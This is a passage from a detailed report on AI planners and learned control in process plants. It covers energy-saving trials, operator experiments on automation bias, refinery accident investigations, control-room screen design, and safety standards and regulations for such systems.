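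$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,\bigl(\bar{E}_b^{\text{rules}} - \bar{E}_b^{\text{AI}}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{E}_b$ is the average energy performance in group $b$ and $w_b$ is the share of time in that group. The AI used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. Before the test, engineers had tuned the ordinary rules, so the gain over a typical building might be larger. The saving was smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran near its capacity and left fewer choices.

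Alternation leaves some uncertainty. The team made software fixes during the trial, so the system changed while it was being tested, and both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because the effects of that choice last for hours. The savings therefore reflect the learned model and the rules together.

The AI kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary rules did. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action. Control then returned to the ordinary rules, and an operator from Trane had to switch the AI back on.

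The AI successfully compensated for a difference between two sensors, but its control then depended on that difference staying the same. The outlet sensor on a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, so the AI learned to give the chiller a setpoint of 47 °F to bring the supply to its limit of 45 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would push the supply above its limit until the software adapted, which would happen only gradually through daily retraining. Such recalibrations did happen in the plant.

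### The cases side by side

| Plant | Software | Who acts | Duration | Comparison | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, butadiene column | Trained policy | Operators for six months, then the policy | 35 days, then over four years | Earlier manual control | About 40% less steam for holding the level | Yokogawa, Control Global |
| Aramco Fadhili, acid gas removal | Several trained policies | The policies | Not stated | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam (preliminary) | Engineer Live |
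| Evonik Oxeno, 1-butene distillation | Search on a grey-box model | Operators | Since late 2024 | Before the dashboard | About 6% less steam | Chemical Processing, Evonik |
| Evonik, Singapore | Learned model for what-if questions | Operators and engineers | Began April 2026 | Partners still to agree | None yet | Evonik and Imubit |
| Google data centres, advice | Search on learned predictions | Operators | From 2016 | Not stated | About 40% less cooling energy | MIT Technology Review |
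| Google data centres, direct control | Search on learned predictions | The software | Nine months | Historical baseline | 12% rising to about 30% better efficiency | Gamble and Gao |
| Google server floor | Planner with a linear model | The planner | One day | One week of PID control | 6% lower cost | Lazic and colleagues |
| Campus and mixed-use building | Search on a learned value function | The software | Three months each | Alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | Luo and colleagues |

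The largest reported savings are supported by the weakest comparisons. This may be a coincidence, since a manually controlled column can have more waste to remove than a well-tuned cooling plant. Even so, the 9 and 13 per cent savings are a better basis than the 40 per cent for predicting the saving at another plant.

### Other explanations for a saving

A before-and-after comparison reflects everything that changed between the two periods. Suppose a column needs 12 tonnes of steam an hour during the colder half of the year and 10 during the warmer half. A company that compares one warm half-year under a planner with the whole previous year will find a saving of 9 per cent even if the planner has no effect. Changes in feed quality, production rate or fouling can distort the comparison in the same way.

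To prepare a plant for AI, engineers repair sensors and retune control loops, which often saves energy even without the AI. Luo and colleagues tuned the ordinary rules before the test, so the results for the rules and the AI both included that improvement. A before-and-after comparison would have included it in the AI's measured gain.

Many chemical plants could alternate controllers, but a process that takes many hours to settle would need blocks longer than a day. Alternation does not work for slow effects such as catalyst ageing, because today's settings affect the catalyst that the other controller uses tomorrow. Operators also learn from the software in advisory mode. Google's operators picked up better practices from the recommendations, and staff at ENEOS Materials say they gain know-how by watching the policy. If such operators then run the plant without the software for a week, they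 will do better than they did before using it, so the comparison will understate the software's contribution.

The reported benefit also depends on the baseline, which was manual control at ENEOS Materials, a set of rules in the two buildings, and separate PID loops on the server floor. No case compares a neural network with a modern MPC controller on the same plant. The server-floor planner achieved its saving with a linear model, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from optimising many settings together and only some from deep learning.

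### Who reports, and what goes unreported

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell or use the software. Yokogawa launched a commercial service based on its algorithm a month before the 2023 announcement, and it sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference. The Google papers also come from employees, but they describe the method and the comparison in enough detail for a reader to find weaknesses. Lazic and colleagues report the conditions in which their planner did worse.

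appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a promotional account, describes a policy trained on a neural network model of a plant. The account claims that an error metric fell by 60 per cent and that manual control fell from 20 days to less than one. It does not identify the plant, the baseline or the measurement period, which readers would need to judge these figures.

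Failed projects are much harder to find. Large chemical companies have all pursued their own projects but published little about the results, good or bad. These gaps distort the evidence even if every published figure is honestly reported. Suppose 20 plants try a system that has no effect, and their measured savings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will typically show a saving of about 9 per cent. If only that plant issues a press release, readers will see only its apparent success.

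### Savings are not safety results

A lower steam bill shows that the software usually chose well, but rare hazardous failures hardly affect the average saving. A controller could save 10 per cent every day, cause one overpressure in ten years, and still have an excellent energy record. The saving can even come from running closer to a limit, as when Evonik's dashboard helps operators reduce their margin on purity.

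Evidence of safety would come from other measurements: how often alarms and interlocks acted per year before and after the change, how long the plant spent near each limit, how often the fallback took over, and how often operators correctly overrode the software. Luo and colleagues come closest to this with their comparison of broken limits. ENEOS Materials had no takeovers or off-specification product over 35 days, which is relevant, but the accounts include no alarm or interlock counts for the four years since. Such counts should be easy to produce, because a modern DCS normally records every alarm and change of mode.

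## Operators: experiments and accident investigations

The case for advisory mode depends on operators catching bad proposals, but a good planner gives them little practice at this. Suppose one proposal in 500 is harmful and operators wrongly reject 2 per cent of the good ones. At four proposals an hour, the rate at ENEOS Materials, they review 500 in just over five days, rejecting about ten good proposals and at most one harmful one. Because almost all their refusals turn out to be unnecessary, operators may reasonably conclude that they should refuse less often.

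### What a useful check requires

An operator needs time to review a proposal before it goes out of date. A planner that recalculates every minute leaves very little time, especially if the operator is also running other units.

The operator also needs information that does not come from the planner. If a level sensor sticks, the planner and an operator who relies on the same reading will both have the level wrong. A second sensor, a colleague's reading at the equipment, or a comparison of the flows in and out can reveal the fault. The planner's forecast is a poor check because it starts from the faulty reading.

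Only someone who knows the process can use this information. For instance, an operator who does not know that a column is close to flooding has no reason to object to a proposal for more steam.

Operators must also be free to refuse the planner's proposals without asking permission. Some at ENEOS Materials evidently doubted that they were. A company can weaken this freedom without changing any rule, for example by publishing each shift's acceptance rate. An operator who refuses a proposal has to find a better move, so operators need regular practice running the plant without the planner.

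### A simulated control room

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After an hour of training, they spent an hour dealing with three faults. One group had written procedures on the screen, and another had the same procedures plus advice from an AI system.

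*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares these two groups, of 23 and 25 people. The AI system used a network of physical equations and probabilities to predict the next ten minutes and choose the actions with the highest expected value. Where the network recommended a range for a setting, a policy trained by reinforcement learning suggested an exact value, and the software discarded any value outside the range. When the tank's pressure control failed, for example, the network recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h and the policy suggested 5.6. The system worked much like an advisory planner, but its predictions came mainly from equations, not plant data.

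The table shows average times in seconds for the 21 members of each group whose performance the team analysed. The reaction is the switch to manual control, and the adjustment is the corrective change that follows.

| Fault | Reaction without advice | Reaction with advice | Adjustment without advice | Adjustment with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
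| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control fails, with many alarms | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

Participants with advice reacted significantly faster to the first two faults, but they made the adjustment significantly faster only for the nitrogen supply. For the temperature fault, the most complex, neither difference was statistically significant and the groups' overall performance did not differ.

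During each run, the experimenters also measured situation awareness by asking participants about the state of the plant and what they expected to happen. Those with advice scored significantly lower. Questionnaire scores after each run showed no significant difference, so participants may not have noticed that they were following the process less closely.

The evidence on workload is mixed. The paper's abstract reports lower workload, but the overall score on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), and only frustration was lower. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later analysed body measurements from 41 of the participants. Participants who received advice had smaller pupils (p = 0.0029), which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower mental effort. Pulse,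 skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Smaller pupils may also mean that people were less engaged, which would fit their lower awareness.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same experiment and rated the group without advice as better overall, while Mietkiewicz and colleagues rated it as worse. Both teams based their categories on recovery time, so the disagreement makes either ranking hard to rely on. Abbas and colleagues found that the two groups were almost equally successful at recovering the plant and avoiding serious consequences.

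Abbas and colleagues treated the system's suggestions as optimal and counted departures from them as errors, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice wrong advice. Larger departures were associated with slower recovery, but this may be because participants who were already struggling were worse at following the suggestions.

According to Amazu and colleagues, many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Participants tended to stop using the AI when it seemed to conflict with the procedures. Others missed a suggestion at first or skipped a crucial step in it. Because of ordinary mistakes like these, an operator who approves a good plan may still carry out a different one.

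*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a later version of the work by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, used a statistical model to predict from the logs whether a participant would handle an upset, and reports 95.8 per cent accuracy. That figure means little without the failure rate, because if 90 per cent of participants had succeeded, a model that always predicted success would have been 90 per cent accurate. The team suggests that the software could offer to take over when the model predicts that the operator will fail, but operators would then have to judge the offer when they were least able to.

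### When the advice is wrong

Researchers distinguish misuse, which is accepting wrong advice, from disuse, which is rejecting correct advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* attributes both to highly reliable but imperfect advice.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures makes people more careful. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing a fault, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced a miss later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no more careful about the diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones as often as the others did. Operators who have seen a planner fail to respond to an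 upset may therefore remain just as willing to accept a bad plan from it, so training would have to include bad plans too.

A higher average score can hide this problem. *Automation* describes a study in which people with a decision aid responded correctly to 88.67 per cent of events, compared with 83.68 per cent for people without it. The aid was right about 88 per cent of the time, so the people using it did roughly as well as if they had always followed it. On the six events where the aid failed, the unaided group responded correctly 97 per cent of the time.

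The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of extra work matters for operators because refusing a planner's proposal usually takes more effort than accepting it.

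### Students and professionals

Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that most participants in the formaldehyde experiment had never worked in a control room. Experienced operators might use advice less because they already know what to do, or they might judge it better because they know how the plant normally behaves.

Evidence from other fields suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias used experts on their own kind of task, and three other studies with such experts found only much weaker evidence of it. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions*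 (2026) found that AI advice improved performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led people into errors they would probably not have made alone. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, although the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, however, cites studies that found inadequate monitoring among experts as well as novices, and more often with highly reliable systems. A process operator may also have only minutes before the proposal expires, whereas a pathologist can usually look at a slide again.

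The missing experiment would give working process operators a plausible but wrong plan and measure how often they reject it. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraning, 2024) describes a laboratory suited to this kind of work, which tests operators individually on a simulated small reactor while the automation fails. One concern there is automatic systems working against each other, as a planner and an existing controller could if both adjusted the same column.

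### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why supervising automation is difficult. Designers automate a plant partly because they regard people as unreliable. They then leave people the tasks nobody knew how to automate, and the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for operators to take over. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall rarely needed knowledge. Operators also learn the plant's current state by controlling it, so those who have only been watching understand it less well. Yet they have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most operator training, because operators get the least practice with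 them.

Her point about checking decisions applies directly to planners. A computer can weigh more variables than a person can follow, and do it faster, so the person cannot check the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator cannot verify a search over 300 future settings, but can judge whether the first move is in a sensible direction and whether the predicted temperature path resembles anything the column has done before.

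Operators in advisory mode still enter every move, but entering a setting that the planner chose gives them no practice in diagnosing the plant or deciding what to do. The formaldehyde experiment supports Bainbridge's point about awareness, which was lower with advice even in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. The experiment could not test the loss of skill over months or years, which may be the larger problem in a plant where the planner works well.

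### When operators should listen

Refusing good advice also causes harm. An operator who ignores a correct warning about flooding may lose the separation, or even trip the unit. *Understanding Is Key* reviews experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people's use of automation depended on their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. They tended to run the plant manually when they trusted themselves more than the automation, and used even unreliable automation when they could no longer cope alone. People who were already overloaded were more likely to stop using the automation if its mistake gave them more work. Operators could lose trust in a planner this way during one bad upset, even if it had performed well before.

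There is also good evidence that correct advice helps. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people performed better with decision aids than with manual control. Abbas and colleagues describe a nuclear-plant study of 32 graduate students in which a system for identifying the right procedure cut errors and decision time by 25 per cent each. Operators can also learn from advice, as they did in Google's data centres. They could learn more about the plant from a planner that finds and explains better moves, provided they study the moves before entering them.

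Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that advice is best suited to situations where people lack time for ordinary procedures. Their results give this conclusion limited support, because the advice made no significant difference during the fault with the most alarms.

### Three accidents

Official accident investigations describe how professionals worked under conditions that no experiment could safely reproduce. None of the three investigations below concerned planners, so any lessons about planners are inferences.

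On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The UK Health and Safety Executive (1997) found that a valve on the outlet of a distillation column was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the column and then the flare system, until a pipe broke. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Their screens gave no adequate overview of the process.

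A planner that relied on the valve signal would have predicted that liquid was leaving the column. The rising level would soon have contradicted this forecast, and a well-designed planner could have reported the mismatch. But the report would have appeared among the 275 alarms unless designers had given it a separate place. A planner that kept proposing moves based on the false valve position would have added to the operators' work.

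At BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that they had pumped liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours while none left the bottom. The level instrument covered only the lowest 9 feet (2.7 metres). The first high-level alarm, set at 72 per cent of the instrument's range, sounded and stayed active. The reading then fell from about 97 to 78 per cent while the liquid rose to about 158 feet (48 metres), and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The flows into and out of the tower appeared on different screens, and no display calculated the balance between them.

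Here a planner would probably have had the same false reading as the operator. A planner with a limit at the first alarm setting would have registered a violation, but the problem would have appeared to be correcting itself because the reading was falling. A simple mass balance would have been more useful, because a tower that receives 100 tonnes an hour and releases none must gain 300 tonnes in three hours, whatever its level gauge reads.

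The operators' last corrective move also made matters worse. When they finally opened the outlet, hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which contributed to the overflow. A planner with the right physical equations might have predicted this. If a planner had been trained on normal operation, its data would have included no examples of a tower nearly full of liquid, and draining the tower would have looked like the obvious remedy.

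On 20 September 2022, during a long process upset at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, liquid naphtha flowed into a fuel gas drum. Two workers drained the drum, and the naphtha formed a vapour cloud that ignited and killed them both. The Chemical Safety Board (2024) identified an alarm flood and poor management of abnormal situations among the safety issues.

The release came from valves that people opened by hand outside the control room. A planner usually has access only to the measurements and actions in the DCS, so it might not detect that someone has opened a valve by hand, and its objective might not include the danger of doing so. During an upset, workers may also be standing next to the equipment that a proposal would affect, and an operator has to know whether they are before approving it.

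None of the three investigation reports lists MPC or learned control as a cause, and none of the companies that ran the plant trials in the previous section reports an accident. This is weak evidence that such control is safe. Operators commonly switch advanced control off during start-ups and major upsets, so it may not be running when the worst accidents happen. The companies also wrote most of the trial accounts themselves. The clearest case of harm from software decisions is still the drained stripper in Alhazmi's simulation.

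### What the screen should show

Designers can apply much of what we learn from the experiments and accidents to the screen. The table shows a hypothetical proposal for a distillation column at 14:10.

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Raise reflux by 3%; expires at 14:14 |
| Impurity if nothing changes | 0.58% at 14:50 (likely range 0.50–0.66%) |
| Impurity with the proposal | 0.44% at 14:50 (likely range 0.36–0.52%) |
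| Limit | 0.50% |
| Reason | Impurity has risen since the feed changed at 13:40 |
| Measurements used | Analyser, last sample at 14:02; three tray temperatures |
| Balance | 50.0 tonnes an hour in, 49.7 out |
| What to expect | Impurity should stop rising by 14:30; if not, stop and reassess |
| Choices | Accept, edit, refuse |

Showing both predicted paths lets the operator see what the proposal is meant to change. A single path that ends below the limit would look reassuring even if the impurity were going to fall anyway. The upper end of the range is 0.52 per cent, so the proposal might still break the limit. Engineers have to check such ranges against past errors, because a narrow range from a badly calibrated model encourages operators to trust the prediction more than they should.

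The reason given for a move should include the measurements behind it, so that an operator who knows the analyser is faulty can reject the proposal at once. A fluent explanation without them could make a bad plan more convincing. The balance comes directly from the flow meters and needs no learned model. At Texas City, a similar line would have shown a large flow in and none out.

Amazu and colleagues observed that some procedures did not specify how long to wait after an action, and that participants were tempted to react immediately. On a slow column, an operator who sees no effect after five minutes may add a second correction before the first has worked. Telling the operator when to expect a response addresses this problem.

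Each edit should trigger a new forecast and limit check before the operator enters anything. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a power-grid experiment with two consoles side by side, one for the simulated live grid and the other for trying out actions first. Plant operators could use a similar arrangement, as long as colour and position made it impossible to mistake the trial screen for the live one. In the formaldehyde experiment, the button that closed a window and the emergency shutdown button were both blue, and one participant pressed the wrong one.

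Refusing a suggested move should take one click, like accepting it. Many companies would want a reason for each refusal because the reasons are useful data, but a compulsory form makes accepting easier than refusing. The software could ask for the reasons at the end of the shift instead. On slow units, it could also sometimes ask operators to choose a move before showing its own. This would give them practice and record how often their independent choices differ from the planner's.

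Engineers should involve operators in choosing what goes on the screen. *Digital Shadow of a Pilot Scale Packed Batch Distillation Column* (Stevnsborg, Gernaey and Huusom, 2025) describes a support screen built for students who run a small ethanol column. The screen estimates quantities the students would otherwise guess, such as the flow of condensed vapour, and lets them enter readings from instruments not connected to the computer. The researchers chose the displayed quantities themselves and say users should be involved next. They did not test whether the screen improved operation.

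### Forecasting alarms without proposing a plan

Some assistants focus on warning operators earlier. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant forecasts alarms from a plant's past and current data. TotalEnergies tested it at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil by heating. BIC Magazine reports that in preliminary results it correctly forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Express Computer gives a lead time of 5 to 10 minutes across pilots that also included Chevron (*Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*).

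In the formaldehyde experiment, participants without advice took 6 to 13 minutes on average to make the corrective adjustment. A warning of twelve minutes could therefore help substantially, but five minutes might be too short. The comparison is rough, since experienced operators on a coking unit may respond much faster or have to use slower remedies.

Neither account gives the number of false warnings or missed events. Five correct warnings out of six would be impressive, but five out of 200 would add to the alarm load the assistant is supposed to reduce. Correct warnings are also hard to count once operators act on them. If an operator cuts the feed and no alarm follows, either the warning prevented the alarm or it was false. Engineers could distinguish the two through a period of shadow running, in which the assistant's warnings are recorded but not shown to operators.

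A pure forecaster avoids some of the planner's problems. It has no optimiser to exploit the model's errors. It can also learn from ordinary records without capturing each valve's true effect, as long as operators keep responding as they did in those records. Even the heater model with the reversed effect would have worked as a forecaster.

Operators still have to diagnose the problem and choose the response, which keeps them in practice but gives them less help in an unfamiliar upset. They may also come to rely on the warnings and watch the process less closely, so an event the system misses could surprise them. The boundary between warning systems and planners is not firm. According to Express Computer, Honeywell's assistant also offers operators "contextual recommendations". Recommending an action requires evidence about its effect, which a record of accurate alarm forecasts does not provide.

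## What standards, law and official guidance require

Few rules mention learned-model planners by name. Most duties come from older rules about hazardous plants and their protective systems. The duties depend heavily on whether the planner advises operators, writes setpoints itself or forms part of a safety function.

### How IEC 61511 counts protection

Functional safety is the part of plant safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, as when an interlock closes a steam valve. The main functional safety standard for the process industries is IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2016, Part 1, 2nd ed.). It separates the safety instrumented system (SIS) from the basic process control system, which includes the distributed control system (DCS), model predictive control (MPC) and any planner that writes setpoints.

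Each function of an SIS has a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how reliably it must work.

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
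| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The second and third columns apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. If a planner raised the demand on an interlock to four times a year, the last column would apply instead, and engineers would have to redo the calculation.

Ordinary control can also reduce risk, for instance by cutting the steam before the pressure reaches the interlock setting, but the standard limits how much of this reduction engineers may count. According to the engineering consultancy Kenexis's podcast on the standard, clause 9.3 limits the risk reduction for an ordinary control layer to a factor of 10. Engineers may count ordinary control at most twice in one accident scenario, and if a control failure starts the scenario, that failure counts as one of the two. The layers must also be independent, and a DCS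 with a standby computer does not count as two layers.

The second limit concerns control failures that start an accident. Kenexis explains that, under clause 8.2.2, engineers may not assume that ordinary control fails dangerously less often than $10^{-5}$ times per hour, or about once every 11 years. To claim a lower rate, a company must design and manage the controller as a safety system, because that rate falls in the range for SIL 1.

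An invented example shows why the second limit matters. Suppose a company will accept a column rupture once in 100,000 years, and the relief valve fails once in 100 demands. Engineers conclude from simulations that the planner will cause a dangerous overpressure only once in 1,000 years. By that estimate, the relief valve alone would be enough, since $0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}$ ruptures per year. But clause 8.2.2 requires them to assume at least 0.088 overpressures a year, so they need to reduce the risk by a further factor of 88, which calls for a SIL 1 interlock.

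They might instead count a pressure limit in the DCS as a layer with a risk reduction of 10, which would lower the risk reduction required from the interlock from 88 to about 9. This would be wrong if the limit and the planner use the same pressure sensor, because one faulty reading could then cause the bad move and disable the limit.

### From advice to a safety function

In advisory mode, the operator starts the accident sequence by entering a bad move. Hazard studies already include operator error, but a planner can change how often errors happen and what pattern they follow. A tired operator slips occasionally, whereas a planner whose model predicts a response in the wrong direction may propose the same wrong move to every shift. The study team therefore has to add "operator accepts a harmful proposal" to its list of causes.

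The planner can also weaken the operator's response to alarms, which many hazard studies count as a protective layer. If the operator asks the planner what to do when an alarm sounds, the same planner error could both cause the upset and prevent the recovery, so the response would no longer be independent of the upset's cause.

When the planner controls the process directly, it is part of the ordinary control system, and both numerical limits apply to it. A filter that checks the planner's actions gets no extra credit for having a mathematical proof. Unless engineers build and manage the filter as a safety system, it can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, and only if it is independent of whatever caused the bad action.

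If the planner or its filter performs a safety function, the full requirements apply to its sensors, software, valves, testing and maintenance. Software written in a general-purpose programming language then falls under part 3 of IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before the revival of neural networks in process control. A table in part 3 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but the standard has no method for showing that a trained network is fit for a safety function.

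ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risk factors and methods for three situations: AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A planner with a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) falls under the second. The British standards catalogue still listed this edition as current. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but does not set requirements.

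Its planned successor is the TS 22440 series of technical specifications. ISO/IEC's proposal for the series keeps the same three situations, adds the effect of security threats on safety, and includes specific details on machine learning. Part 2 gives guidance, and *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples of application. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so a company should not yet claim that its planner conforms to the series.

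### Japan's guidelines for plants

Japan has the most detailed official advice on AI in chemical plants. A liaison council on petroleum complexes, made up of the three ministries and agencies responsible for industry, fire safety and labour, published the second edition of its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (March 2021). The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) circulated the revision to local authorities as advice, so the guidelines do not replace any legal duty.

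The guidelines adapt an earlier edition of the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) from AIST, a national research institute, and divide quality into three levels. Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve, such as never causing equipment to run outside its safe limits. External quality is what the learned part must do for the system to achieve this, such as proposing only settings within a permitted range. Internal quality covers the data, the model, the software and its upkeep, under eight headings.

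External quality is rated on two scales, an AI safety level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, and an AI performance level of 0, 1 or 2. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for internal quality. The safety level depends on the harm a wrong output could cause and on what people do with the output.

| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output acts directly | A person confirms the AI's decision | AI only informs a person's decision |
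|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or damage of at least ¥100 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Other injuries needing treatment, or at least ¥10 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than ¥10 million | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Scratches that people could easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

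A SIL assessment determines how much risk reduction each protective system must provide. If it assigns SIL 2 or higher to the learned component, the company must change the design, because the Liaison Council prohibits machine learning at those levels. A component that meets AISL 1 does not automatically qualify for SIL 1. Independent protection such as an interlock can reduce the harm that engineers have to assume, and a reliable, always-active check on the AI's output can lower the level by one. Using an ensemble does not lower the level, because the guidelines treat all its networks as a single component.

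In the guidelines' example of a system that recommends operating settings, the operator is assumed to make the decisions and interlocks to protect the plant. The resulting level is between 0 and 0.2. According to the example, engineers should also verify any simulator that generates the data, test a reinforcement-learning policy before use, and update the model after changes to equipment or procedures. They should restrict the range of outputs because an optimiser that pushes conditions to the limit may make operation unstable.

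The companion *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes seven projects, two of them on optimising operation. In one, by the oil company ENEOS and the AI firm Preferred Networks, a model learned from historical data how the process affects future product properties and flows, and the system sent its chosen settings directly to the plant. The system had to report when the plant was outside the range of the model's training data. The companies used the rate of missed reports as a safety metric, meaning how often the system judged the plant to be within that range when it was not. This is a more useful target than average accuracy because a planner can exploit the model's errors.

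The other project, by Yokogawa and JSR, apparently involved the butadiene column that later belonged to ENEOS Materials. The companies tested the policy on a year of real plant data. In the Liaison Council's summary, the operator judges each recommendation, which puts the project in the right-hand column of the table above. The project moved to the left-hand column in 2022, when the policy began setting the valves itself. If a wrong output could injure someone badly enough to need treatment, the guidelines would then call for a SIL assessment, whereas AISL 0.2 had been enough before the change.

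The table assigns a large benefit to human involvement but doesn't account for how well people detect bad proposals. The experiments in the previous section suggest that this benefit could be too large. The guidelines also exclude hardware failures, cybersecurity and operators' procedures, so a company has to assess these separately.

### Advice from CISA and the HSE

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, including a distributed control system (DCS).

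The advice has four principles: understand AI, consider whether its use in the plant is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but says companies may also apply it to statistical models and other automation. Companies could therefore apply it to a planner whether its model is linear or a neural network.

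The listed risks include several discussed earlier, such as model drift, false alarms and the loss of manual skill. CISA adds that attackers could manipulate the model, its data or its software to bypass safety measures. A safety study that considers only accidental errors would miss such attacks. For example, an attacker who alters the training data might make a planner underestimate pressure only at high feed rates, and an average accuracy score could easily hide that error.

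The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law and applies it to AI as to any other technology. It outlined this approach in January 2026, according to the trade site HSE Network in *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The HSE says that an employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must carry out a risk assessment and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including the risk from cyberattack. The underlying law, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them.

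The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is still collecting evidence on AI. Its 2025 survey found more than 250 current and potential uses of AI that could affect health and safety, and the control of equipment and process plant was one of four main areas, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker reports in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*. The uses were self-reported, so the count does not show how common planners are. For 2026/27 the HSE plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI, and research on how handing thinking over to software affects people's performance in major-hazard industries. The HSE's *Health and safety updates* (March 2026) invited engineers and safety professionals in process industries to take a survey for that research.

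### When the EU AI Act and Machinery Regulation apply

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A planner could become high-risk in two ways.

The first route to high-risk classification under the EU AI Act is the list of uses in Annex III, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That heading does not list ordinary chemical production, so a plant that makes solvents or synthetic rubber is not critical infrastructure under the Act merely because it is large or dangerous, or because another law calls it critical. A waterworks or a district heating plant could fall under the heading.

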